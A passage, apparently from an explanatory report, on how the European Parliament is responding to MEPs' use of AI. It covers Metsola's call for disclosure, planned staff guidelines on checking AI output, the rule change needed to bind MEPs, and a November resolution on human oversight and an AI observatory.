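The guidelines were not ready either. On 4 November Griera reported that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had told MEPs at an event there not to rely too heavily on AI. She said that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace "the constructive debate with a colleague". She also wanted lawmakers to disclose their use of AI, which the current rules do not require, so that voters could hold them to account.

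At the same event, Chiocchetti said that the administration would soon present new guidelines to the Parliament's leadership. The guidelines would ask people to be open about using AI, keep sensitive files out of public tools and check everything before it goes out. Checking would probably help most, because it would catch an invented law whether or not anyone had admitted to using a chatbot, and would move the work from the Parliament's lawyers back to the office that caused the problem.

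For MEPs, however, the guidelines may be only advice. To make them binding, the Parliament would probably have to change its rules of procedure, which takes a majority of all its members, not just of those who vote. The change would go through the constitutional affairs committee. When the committee chairs asked the secretary-general for guidelines in July, they heard that the job might fall to that committee instead.

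The same committee prepared the November resolution, under Emmanouil Kefalogiannis of the EPP, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026). The resolution calls for human oversight of AI in the EU institutions and rules out purely automated political decisions. It also proposes an "AI observatory", a small unit with no extra budget that would help committees evaluate AI laws, according to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026). Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times mentions a new duty for MEPs to disclose their use of AI.
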